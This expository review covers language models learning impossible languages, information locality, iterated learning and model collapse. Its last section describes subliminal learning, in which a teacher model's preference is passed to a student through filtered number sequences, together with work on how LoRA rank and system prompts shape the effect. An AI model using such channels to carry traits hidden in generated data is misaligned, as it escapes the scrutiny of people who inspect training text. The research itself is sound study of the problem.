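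Researchers usually measure how easily a model learns a language by its perplexity on held-out sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity doubles with each extra bit of average loss per token. A learning curve plots perplexity against training steps, and a language counts as easier if its curve is lower or falls faster.

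The comparison is fair only if both languages contain the same amount of information. Anyone who knows the rule can undo each alteration in the table, so an ideal predictor would reach the same total loss on the altered text as on its unaltered control. But shuffling every sentence into a different random order adds information that no learner can predict. For a sentence of nine different tokens, this adds at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per token, which can raise even the best possible perplexity about fourfold.

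Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights, from scratch five times on each language. The perplexity curves separated after about 500 training steps. Random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by shuffles that applied one fixed order to all sentences of the same length. Fixed shuffles within small windows had lower perplexity, and it fell further as the window shrank. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the languages with displaced markers barely differed from theirs.

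Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a rule that affects only one marker per verb barely changes it. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured the surprisal of the marker itself, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came directly after the verb. The models also learned to predict the marker four tokens or four words later, but less well, and they did better when the distance was counted in tokens than in words.

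The models used similar internal steps for the natural rule and the two unnatural counting rules. Kallini and colleagues copied internal signals from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, and checked whether the model then predicted the plural marker. In all three languages, information about the subject's number moved from the subject's position to the last position before the marker. With the natural rule, copying the signals made the model predict the plural marker almost every time after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than with the counting rules.

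### More languages, smaller differences

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the test to 12 languages from four families. They trained GPT-2 small three times on each language and on each of its shuffled and reversed variants, using translations of the same sentences (about 10 million words in the English version). In 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every variant at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was not statistically significant. In several languages, including French and Portuguese, the real language's advantage shrank as training went on.

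Comparing across languages gave a weaker result. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. When Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate real from impossible languages by their perplexities, it reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect separation.

Languages that break a common pattern are harder to distinguish from real ones than shuffled languages are. Languages that put the verb before the object, such as English, usually have prepositions, while those that put it after, such as Japanese, usually have postpositions. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such patterns one at a time, for example by turning "in the house" into "the house in". They call the altered languages implausible, not impossible. They trained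 GPT-2 small and a model that fills in hidden words on 100 million words each of English, Japanese and the altered versions.

By the end of training, only one of the ten altered languages, English with verbs and objects swapped, had significantly higher perplexity than its control. Over the whole course of training, all five English variants were significantly harder, but none of the Japanese ones were. The results were more consistent when models chose between two versions of a sentence that differed only in the relevant word order. In all ten cases, models trained on the real language chose the right version more often than models trained on the altered one, though the models trained on altered languages still did far better than chance.

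### Nine languages without a clear preference

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion from Kallini and colleagues with a similar method. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Greek, Hebrew and Russian, and on six alterations of each. For every pair they calculated

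(1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ),

where Bᵢ and Mᵢ are the perplexities on the real and the altered language at the i-th of N checkpoints. A positive value means that the altered language was easier.

The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made the language harder in eight of nine cases. Reversing whole sentences made it harder in only two of nine, and so did exchanging the first and third tokens of each sentence. For the other three alterations combined, the real language was easier in 16 of 27 cases.

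Many pairs of curves almost coincided, but this count gives tiny differences as much weight as large ones. Ziv and colleagues also report about an hour of computing for each of the 81 datasets, which suggests a single run per dataset. Some of the 26 results that favoured the altered language may therefore be due to chance. The data are good evidence that GPT-2 has no strong, general preference for real languages under these conditions, but weak evidence that it prefers altered ones.

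### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When neighbouring tokens were swapped, Yang and colleagues found the real language easier in 11 of 12 cases, and Ziv and colleagues in eight of nine. The results conflict most clearly on full reversal, which made all 12 languages harder in Yang and colleagues' study but only two of nine in Ziv and colleagues'. An average over alterations therefore depends heavily on which ones the experimenter includes. Shuffling a whole sentence, for example, disturbs almost every word, while swapping two tokens leaves most of the sentence intact.

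The studies also split text into different units. Ziv and colleagues split it at spaces, so their alterations moved whole words. Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues mostly used pieces of words, so a shuffle could also break up "bookshelf", separating "books" from "he" and "lf". Adjacent pieces of a word are easy to predict from one another, so separating them may have made the shuffled languages harder to learn for reasons unrelated to grammar. Ziv and colleagues do not expect the tokeniser to affect comparisons within a language. They concede that other settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, could shift the learning curves in either direction, but argue that a convincing link to human learning should not depend on such details.

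The real and altered languages also differed in information content. Yang and colleagues rearranged the words inside noun phrases in four languages, using five fixed orders. Two of these orders occur in no known language, and one of them produces phrases like "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity fell for all five orders in all four languages, though significantly only in English. Yang and colleagues attribute this to lost variation. English speakers usually put a number before an adjective but also say "a beautiful five days", so forcing every phrase into one order makes the text more predictable. However, in a test that compared the probabilities of original and rearranged sentences, the models trained on real languages generalised better than those trained on the two unattested orders.

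Errors in the altered text can raise perplexity. Xu and colleagues used an automatic parser to find the phrases to swap. When they checked the swaps of English verbs and objects, only 74 per cent were correct. The verb-object variant was the only one that ended with significantly higher perplexity, and the errors may be part of the reason.

Comparing perplexity across languages adds differences that have nothing to do with impossibility. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its alterations. Russian and Italian, for instance, had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages, so a model's perplexity cannot sort languages into possible and impossible ones. But the same result could occur even if every real language had lower perplexity than its own alterations, provided languages differed enough in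 vocabulary or word endings.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggested that the bias GPT-2 shares with human language is a preference for information locality, where words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Limited memory could explain this preference in people. A transformer can look back at any token in its context, so it is less obvious why it would have the same preference.

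Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a measure, m-local entropy. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the previous m − 1 symbols:

H(Yₜ | Yₜ₋ₘ₊₁, …, Yₜ₋₁).

A fixed shuffle leaves the total information in a sentence unchanged but can raise its m-local entropy by moving related words apart. Someya and colleagues found that both transformers and LSTMs did worse on English as its m-local entropy rose, even with total information held constant. They found the same for artificial languages generated by small random machines, so the result does not depend on the particular alterations of English.

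Information locality also helps to explain why reversed languages are an unclear case. In a long text, m-local entropy is the entropy of m neighbouring symbols minus the entropy of m − 1 neighbouring symbols. Reversing the text changes neither entropy. Apart from effects at the ends of sentences, locality therefore predicts that a reversed language should be about as easy to learn as the original, which fits the small gaps that Kallini and colleagues found. Locality cannot explain larger gaps like the one reported in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), where the final loss was 1.81 for reversed text and 0.83 for the original, but each figure comes from a single training run.

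McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested locality in a more controlled way. They generated several independent streams of symbols and either joined them end to end or interleaved them. With two streams, the joined version is x₁x₂x₃… y₁y₂y₃… and the interleaved version is x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃y₃…. Both contain the same symbols and the same amount of information, but in the interleaved version the preceding symbol does not help predict the next one, because it belongs to the other stream. With k + 1 streams, none of the previous k symbols helps.

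They trained GPT-2 on eight such languages, with k from 1 to 8, and on a joined control for each. Every model came within 1 per cent of the lowest possible loss. But the models took longer to learn the interleaved languages, with most of the difference in the first 5,000 steps. The delay generally grew with k. Locality affected how fast GPT-2 learned a language but not how well it eventually predicted the language. This agrees with the order of learning in pretraining, where models match the frequencies of short sequences before those of longer ones.

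A masked model, which predicts hidden symbols from the context on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as their controls. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from predicting text in one direction. The two models also differed in other ways, such as how they encode position, so the cause is uncertain.

### Random languages or soft biases

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the experiments do not reveal a human-like bias, because the languages on which models do badly are random or more complex. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. A shuffle that depends on sentence length creates a different random language for each length, and any theory would predict that many languages are harder to learn than one. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner must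 do badly on some data, so a few failures prove little. Bowers and Mitchell give more weight to the successes, because a model that easily learns reversed or partly reversed languages cannot be an adequate model of human learning. They add that language models need far more text than children do, as one would expect of learners without human biases.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reply to Bowers and Mitchell in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. Bowers and Mitchell claim that Kallini and colleagues found only two of the altered languages harder than English, but Futrell and Mahowald point out that all of them were harder. Both descriptions have some basis, since English always had the lowest perplexity but its lead over the reversed and counting languages was small. Complexity also fails to explain why the interleaved languages took longer to learn than the controls, since a short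 rule generates them from the controls.

The deeper disagreement is about what a model must do to be informative. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models have soft biases, which make some rules easier to learn without excluding others, and that two of these, information locality and low sensitivity, match real properties of language. They do not claim that the models share all human biases or can learn only human languages. The biases could be useful for many tasks besides language. They see the success of such models as evidence against the idea that biases for learning language must be absolute and specific to language, but not against innate biases in general.

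They also question whether people find impossible languages harder to learn. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Defenders of Universal Grammar cite the same experiment because it found that the brain uses different regions for possible and impossible rules. Learning curves for models provide no obvious counterpart to that brain evidence.

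Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose treating the models' successes and failures as clues. If a model learns an impossible language too easily, researchers could change its design and test it again. They suggest, for example, reducing a model's memory for long stretches of text, which might strengthen its preference for locality. Researchers would still need to explain how each change relates to something in human learning.

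Most of these experiments used models about the size of GPT-2 small, so their results may not hold for larger ones. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that models with billions of weights did about as well on impossible languages as on possible ones after fine-tuning, while models with millions of weights did markedly worse on the impossible ones. This suggests that the preference weakens with scale. But fine-tuned models have already learned from ordinary text and may be translating the impossible language back into one they know, so the result does not show how easily a large model would learn an impossible language from scratch.

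Even a reliable difference in learning speed would explain the world's languages only if it affected how languages change, perhaps because small differences accumulate over generations of learners.

### Hierarchical and linear rules

Much of the linguistic argument concerns hierarchy, which perplexity on shuffled text tests only indirectly. Grammatical rules refer to phrases and how they nest, not to positions in a string. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues never compared an impossible language with one whose rule refers to phrases. For example, their natural marker rule puts the marker directly after the verb, so a learner could treat it as a counting rule with a count of zero.

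English questions provide a more direct test, because a network can follow either the main-verb rule or the first-auxiliary rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) found that only a design that processed each sentence according to its tree structure consistently favoured hierarchical rules, both on questions and on a second task. They took this as a sign that human-like generalisation requires such structure in the architecture.

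Later work by Ahuja and colleagues counts against that conclusion, because transformers with no built-in trees learned the main-verb rule from ordinary language modelling. Futrell and Mahowald cite this as a case of learning from indirect evidence, in which sentences that are not questions help the model learn how questions are formed.

Description length illustrates the idea. Suppose a noun phrase can be plain, as in "the dog", or can contain a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. A grammar with phrases needs three rules for noun phrases and a fourth to combine a subject, a verb and an object. A grammar that lists sequences of word types needs 3 × 3 = 9 patterns for the same sentences. If a verb can take two objects, the list needs 27 patterns, while the grammar with phrases needs only one more rule. But if every noun phrase in the data is plain, a single pattern is enough, and the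 list is shorter than the grammar with phrases. A learner that favours short descriptions would therefore discover phrases only from varied text. Once it has phrases, "the auxiliary of the main verb" is easy to state.

Ahuja and colleagues found that their transformers tended to generalise hierarchically on datasets for which a hierarchical grammar was the simplest explanation. The training data can therefore affect which of the two rules a model learns without including any questions on which the rules give different results. A small share of examples that do distinguish the rules can also affect the choice directly, as in the RoBERTa experiments.

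Any explanation must also account for the effect of the training objective, since the other objectives that Ahuja and colleagues tried did not consistently lead to the main-verb rule. A general preference for short descriptions could explain this difference if the loss determines which parts of the text the network has to describe. Because the architecture was the same, the difference could not come from a fixed preference for hierarchical rules built into the transformer.

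## What survives when models learn from other models

When learners pass on what they have learned, a small difference in how easily they acquire two languages can determine which one survives. In this process, called iterated learning, each learner trains on the output of the one before. People learn their first language this way, from speakers who were once learners themselves. Language models learn this way when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote.

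### Where a chain of learners ends

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, calculated where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. All the learners share a prior P(h), the probability they give each language h before they hear anything. After hearing the data d, a learner gives each language the posterior probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

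The learner then chooses one language and produces data for the next learner. Suppose learners sample from the posterior, so that they choose a language one time in five if its posterior probability is 20 per cent. The chain then converges to the prior. After enough learners, the probability that a learner speaks language h is P(h), whatever language the chain started with.

Take two languages, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Speakers of A say "blue house" nine times in ten and "house blue" otherwise, and speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears a single phrase. If the chain starts with a speaker of B, there are two possibilities for the first learner:

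- With probability 0.9 the phrase is "house blue", and the posterior probability of A is 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21.
- With probability 0.1 the phrase is "blue house", and the posterior probability of A is 0.95.

The first learner therefore chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.28. A learner chooses A with probability 0.88 after hearing a speaker of A and 0.28 after hearing a speaker of B, so the second learner chooses A with probability 0.28 × 0.88 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.45. The probability is 0.55 for the third learner and approaches 0.70 for later ones. At 0.70, about 8.4 of every 100 learners switch from A to B (12 per cent of 70) and about 8.4 switch from B to A (28 per cent of 30), so the share who speak A stays the same.

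The amount of data each learner sees affects only how fast the chain converges. With three phrases per learner, the first learner chooses A with probability 0.08 instead of 0.28, but the probability still converges to 0.70. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the starting language is a single piece of information, while the prior affects every learner. The theorem holds only if the chain can move from either language to the other. If speakers made no errors and the two languages shared no phrases, every learner would copy the first speaker's language.

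### Learners who pick the likeliest language

The result changes if learners always choose the language with the highest posterior probability. The table gives the probability that a learner speaks A when the chain again starts with B and phrases are 90 or 60 per cent reliable.

| Learner | Sampling, 90% | Sampling, 60% | Likeliest, 90% | Likeliest, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1 |
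| Second | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Tenth | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1 |
| In the limit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |

At 60 per cent reliability, "house blue" is too weak a clue to overcome the prior. A scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and B scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so every learner chooses A, even though the prior favours A by only 70 to 30. At 90 per cent reliability, the clue always outweighs the prior. Learners follow whatever phrase they hear, and because one in ten hears a misleading phrase, the chain drifts to an even split. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result.

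Even a tiny bias can have a large effect if the languages overlap. Suppose that half of all phrases are the same in A and B, and that the prior probability of A is only 0.51. A learner who hears a shared phrase can rely only on the prior, and so chooses A. A speaker of A then follows a speaker of B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, while the reverse change has probability 0.05. In the long run, 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92 per cent, of the speakers in the chain speak A.

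Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) conclude in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong linguistic universals, which undermines one argument for strong innate constraints on language learning. This effect also means that researchers can't infer the strength of a bias from the resulting languages unless they know how learners choose among possible languages.

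It is uncertain whether neural networks find the most likely hypothesis or sample hypotheses according to their probability. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as a way of finding the most likely hypothesis. But experiments comparing stochastic gradient descent with Bayesian sampling suggest that the two behave similarly, at least roughly and for wide networks.

The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a modelling study of language change, cites work by Navarro and colleagues in which learners with different biases shared a chain and the strongest biases came to dominate. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), people learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged to the learners' biases, as predicted. However, Smith, Perfors and colleagues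 (2017) warn in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* that the relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward.

### Quantifiers

For quantity words, researchers have measured both the bias of single networks and its effect in a chain. "At least four" is upward monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when its predicate becomes more general. For example, if at least four dots are dark red, then at least four dots are red. "At most three" is downward monotone, because a true sentence stays true when its predicate becomes more specific. "An even number of" is neither, because either change can make an even count odd. In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that every simple determiner in every language is monotone or joins two monotone meanings with "and".

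In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review the evidence that such meanings are easier to learn. In a 2019 experiment, they trained LSTMs to classify whether a sentence with an invented determiner was true of a series of objects. Over 30 runs, the networks regularly learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". "At most 3" had the same advantage. The networks started from random weights, so the preference could not have come from prior exposure to a language, as it might in human subjects.

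Two determiners may differ in ways besides monotonicity, so Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) trained networks on a wide range of automatically generated quantifiers. The less monotone a quantifier was, the harder it was to learn. Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter descriptions in a suitable logical language, so languages might favour them because they are simple to represent. In a regression on the same data, ease of learning predicted monotonicity better than description length did, though the two are closely linked.

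Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) then put networks into chains of 300 generations, with ten networks in each generation. A network in one generation judged, for a limited number of situations, whether its quantifier was true, and a network in the next generation learned from those judgements. The chains started from random quantifiers, which are almost never close to monotone. For many combinations of training length and number of examples, the quantifiers became almost fully monotone.

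Conservativity is one universal that does not fit this account. All simple determiners seem to be conservative, which means, for example, that "every student passed" is equivalent to "every student is a student who passed". People who passed but are not students never affect whether such a sentence is true. Networks learned conservative and non-conservative quantifiers equally fast. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik mention that their encoding treated students and people who passed symmetrically, which may have hidden a difference. They also think conservativity probably comes from how sentences combine meanings rather than from how single words are learned.

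### Ten generations of self-training

Yi Ren and colleagues applied the theory to language models in 2024. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), they proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, provided that learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. In a chain of samplers, this means that the prior becomes more visible in the text with each generation, but the text's biases never become stronger than the prior's. Exceeding the prior requires something like the learners who always pick the likeliest language.

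Guo and colleagues tested the theory on models whose weights change. They started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote continuations for 50,000 short prompts, and a fresh copy of the original pretrained model trained on those continuations for three epochs. Changes could therefore accumulate in the text but not in the weights, which matches the theorem's assumption that every learner starts with the same prior. The experiment doesn't show what might happen if a developer kept training the same copy. Because the prior is that of a pretrained model, the results also reflect LLaMA-2's pretraining data, as well as any bias of transformers in general.

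The main measure was compositionality, the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar forms. Guo and colleagues calculated it as the rank correlation, across pairs of sentences, between differences in who did what to whom and differences in grammatical structure. Text written by people scored 0.43. They ran the chain without a filter, with a filter that kept a random 70 per cent of the passages, and with one that kept the 70 per cent that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

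| Filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Task-based | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall with two pressures that Simon Kirby and colleagues identified in chains of human learners in 2015. Learning favours languages that are easy to compress, and a compositional language is easier to compress than a list of unrelated words. But a language that uses one word for everything is even easier to compress, so structure survives only if speakers also have to make themselves understood. On this account, the task-based filter supplied the missing pressure to communicate.

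Steady decay would not explain the rise, but the models might simply have removed errors and oddities from the original text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues repeated the chain with artificial text that was perfectly regular from the start. Compositionality rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by the third generation and then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but a rise of 0.02 is weak support for the most important claim, because the five runs of the unfiltered chain on ordinary text ended anywhere from 0.29 to 0.33.

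A rise and fall is also compatible with steady movement towards a prior, as long as there are more than two languages. Suppose each learner turns an irregular language into a compositional one with probability 0.3, and a compositional one into a degenerate one with probability 0.1. If a chain starts with the irregular language, the probability of the compositional one rises to 0.63 at the fifth learner and falls to 0.48 by the tenth. These transition probabilities are the same for every learner, and the chain moves closer to its final state at every step.

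The effect of the filter is larger and easier to trust. A second evaluator from a different family of models gave almost the same result, with a final score of 0.47. The random filter shows that discarding text is not enough to produce it. But no condition selected fluent or well-formed passages without also testing whether their content came across, so the need to communicate may not have caused the effect.

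Another experiment suggests that languages may degenerate even when there is some need to communicate. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players name coloured shapes in an invented language so that the partner could pick out the right one. The languages that pairs of language models developed varied less and were more degenerate than those of human pairs. Pairs of one human and one model produced languages closer to the human ones. Guo and colleagues cite the models' languages as a case of compression without communicative pressure. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues told the models in their prompts that success mattered and which exchanges had succeeded, and they describe this as a pressure to be expressive.

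Each condition in the self-training study had only five runs, and Guo and colleagues estimate that their nominal 95 per cent intervals cover the true value only 81 to 83 per cent of the time. They obtained very similar figures with a second model, Mistral-7B, but they used the same procedure and measures, so this is not an independent replication.

### Loss without a learning bias

Model collapse is the progressive degradation of models trained on generated data, though a 2025 count cited by Guo and colleagues found at least eight definitions of the term. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024 and gave a statistical explanation, in which rare events disappear because each generation learns from a finite sample. This explanation doesn't require the learner to have any preference.

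When models learn from other models, rare patterns are lost first, even if the learner has no bias towards any pattern. If each learner copies the frequencies in its data exactly and writes 50,000 passages for the next one, a construction that occurs in one passage on average will be missing from 37 per cent of such samples. Once it is missing, no later learner can produce it. After ten generations, it has disappeared in 84 per cent of these chains of learners. A construction that starts with ten occurrences disappears in about 18 per cent of chains within ten generations, and one that starts with a hundred almost never does.

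In the self-training study, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Sampling error alone would produce a difference in that direction, but it is a weaker explanation here because each generation restarted from a model that had learned the lost constructions and could have reintroduced them.

The direction of change is a better test for a learning bias, which should push all chains the same way. Sampling error has no preferred direction, so if two forms are equally common, each should win in about half the chains. In the self-training study, the share of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to between 0.85 and 0.89 in all five English runs, and it also rose in German and Turkish. Rare irregular forms were lost first. By the third generation the models wrote "wringed" for "wrung", while "went"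 mostly survived to the end.

But the settings for generating text can also push every chain the same way. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.8 before rescaling. A variant with a 10 per cent probability then appears only 6 per cent of the time. After three generations it would fall to 1.3 per cent, even if every network learned its data perfectly. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, regularity still rose to 0.81. This is evidence of a bias in the learners, although the default settings also discarded the least likely tokens, which has an effect similar to lowering the temperature.

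Both explanations assume that the chain receives no new information. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) modelled learners who each observed the world once and passed on their beliefs through a channel of limited capacity. The learners estimated the probabilities of three outcomes. When the channel carried less than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first. Above about 10 bits, knowledge accumulated almost as well as with perfect communication. Similarly, Guo and colleagues cite work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models avoided collapse when generated text was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

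### Traits that pass through numbers

In iterated learning and model collapse, the text contains the pattern that spreads or disappears. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a different kind of transmission, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then filtered out anything except numbers and trained a student model on the sequences. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often. The effect depended on the teacher and the student having started from the same weights.

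A calculation for a single training step shows why a shared start could matter. Let both models start from the weights θ, and let the teacher move a small distance εu in a direction u that strengthens its love of cats. On an input x about numbers, its output changes by about εJu, where the matrix J contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. The student then takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to bring its output on x closer to the teacher's. With squared error, its weights change by

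Δθ = ηε JᵀJu.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is u · Δθ = ηε|Ju|², which cannot be negative. So if u was the direction that most reduced a "love of cats" loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though x has nothing to do with cats.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its output on numbers is w₁ + w₂, and its liking for cats is w₁. The teacher raises w₁ by 1, which also raises its output on numbers by 1. A student trained to match that output raises both weights by ½, and so acquires half of the teacher's new liking for cats. If the student is wired differently, so that its output on numbers is w₂ − w₁, the same training lowers w₁ and makes the student like cats less.

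The argument guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, since |Ju|² may be close to zero, and it covers only one small step. In the cat experiment, the teacher and student had identical weights and only the teacher's instructions differed, so the calculation applies only to the extent that an instruction changes the outputs as a small change in the weights would.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) challenged the generality of the effect. LoRA fine-tuning, which some of the experiments on emergent misalignment also used, trains only a low-rank matrix added to frozen weights. Nief and colleagues trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences per animal and varied the rank. Transmission was weak at very low and very high ranks and peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It never appeared for dolphins. The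 effect vanished when they trained all the weights.

It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. The table shows the figures at rank 32 after training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
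|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |

Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular tokens. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when they applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and almost none remained when they applied them everywhere else. The student had apparently learned to express the teacher's preference in response to a word that was present throughout training.

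These experiments hold the data fixed and change the learner. A student can fit the number sequences in at least two ways. It can adjust its digits directly, or it can adopt the preference that influenced the teacher's digits. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student finds a solution in which the digits and the preference are entangled. The rank of the update, which developers usually choose in order to save memory, then determines whether the student acquires the trait.

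The effect may not be an artifact of LoRA in every case. When Nief and colleagues tried higher LoRA ranks, they found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had. They also found it in Google's Gemma 3, though not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues observed it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI fine-tunes by a method it has not published. The dependence on LoRA is therefore well supported for the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, but unknown for the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable.
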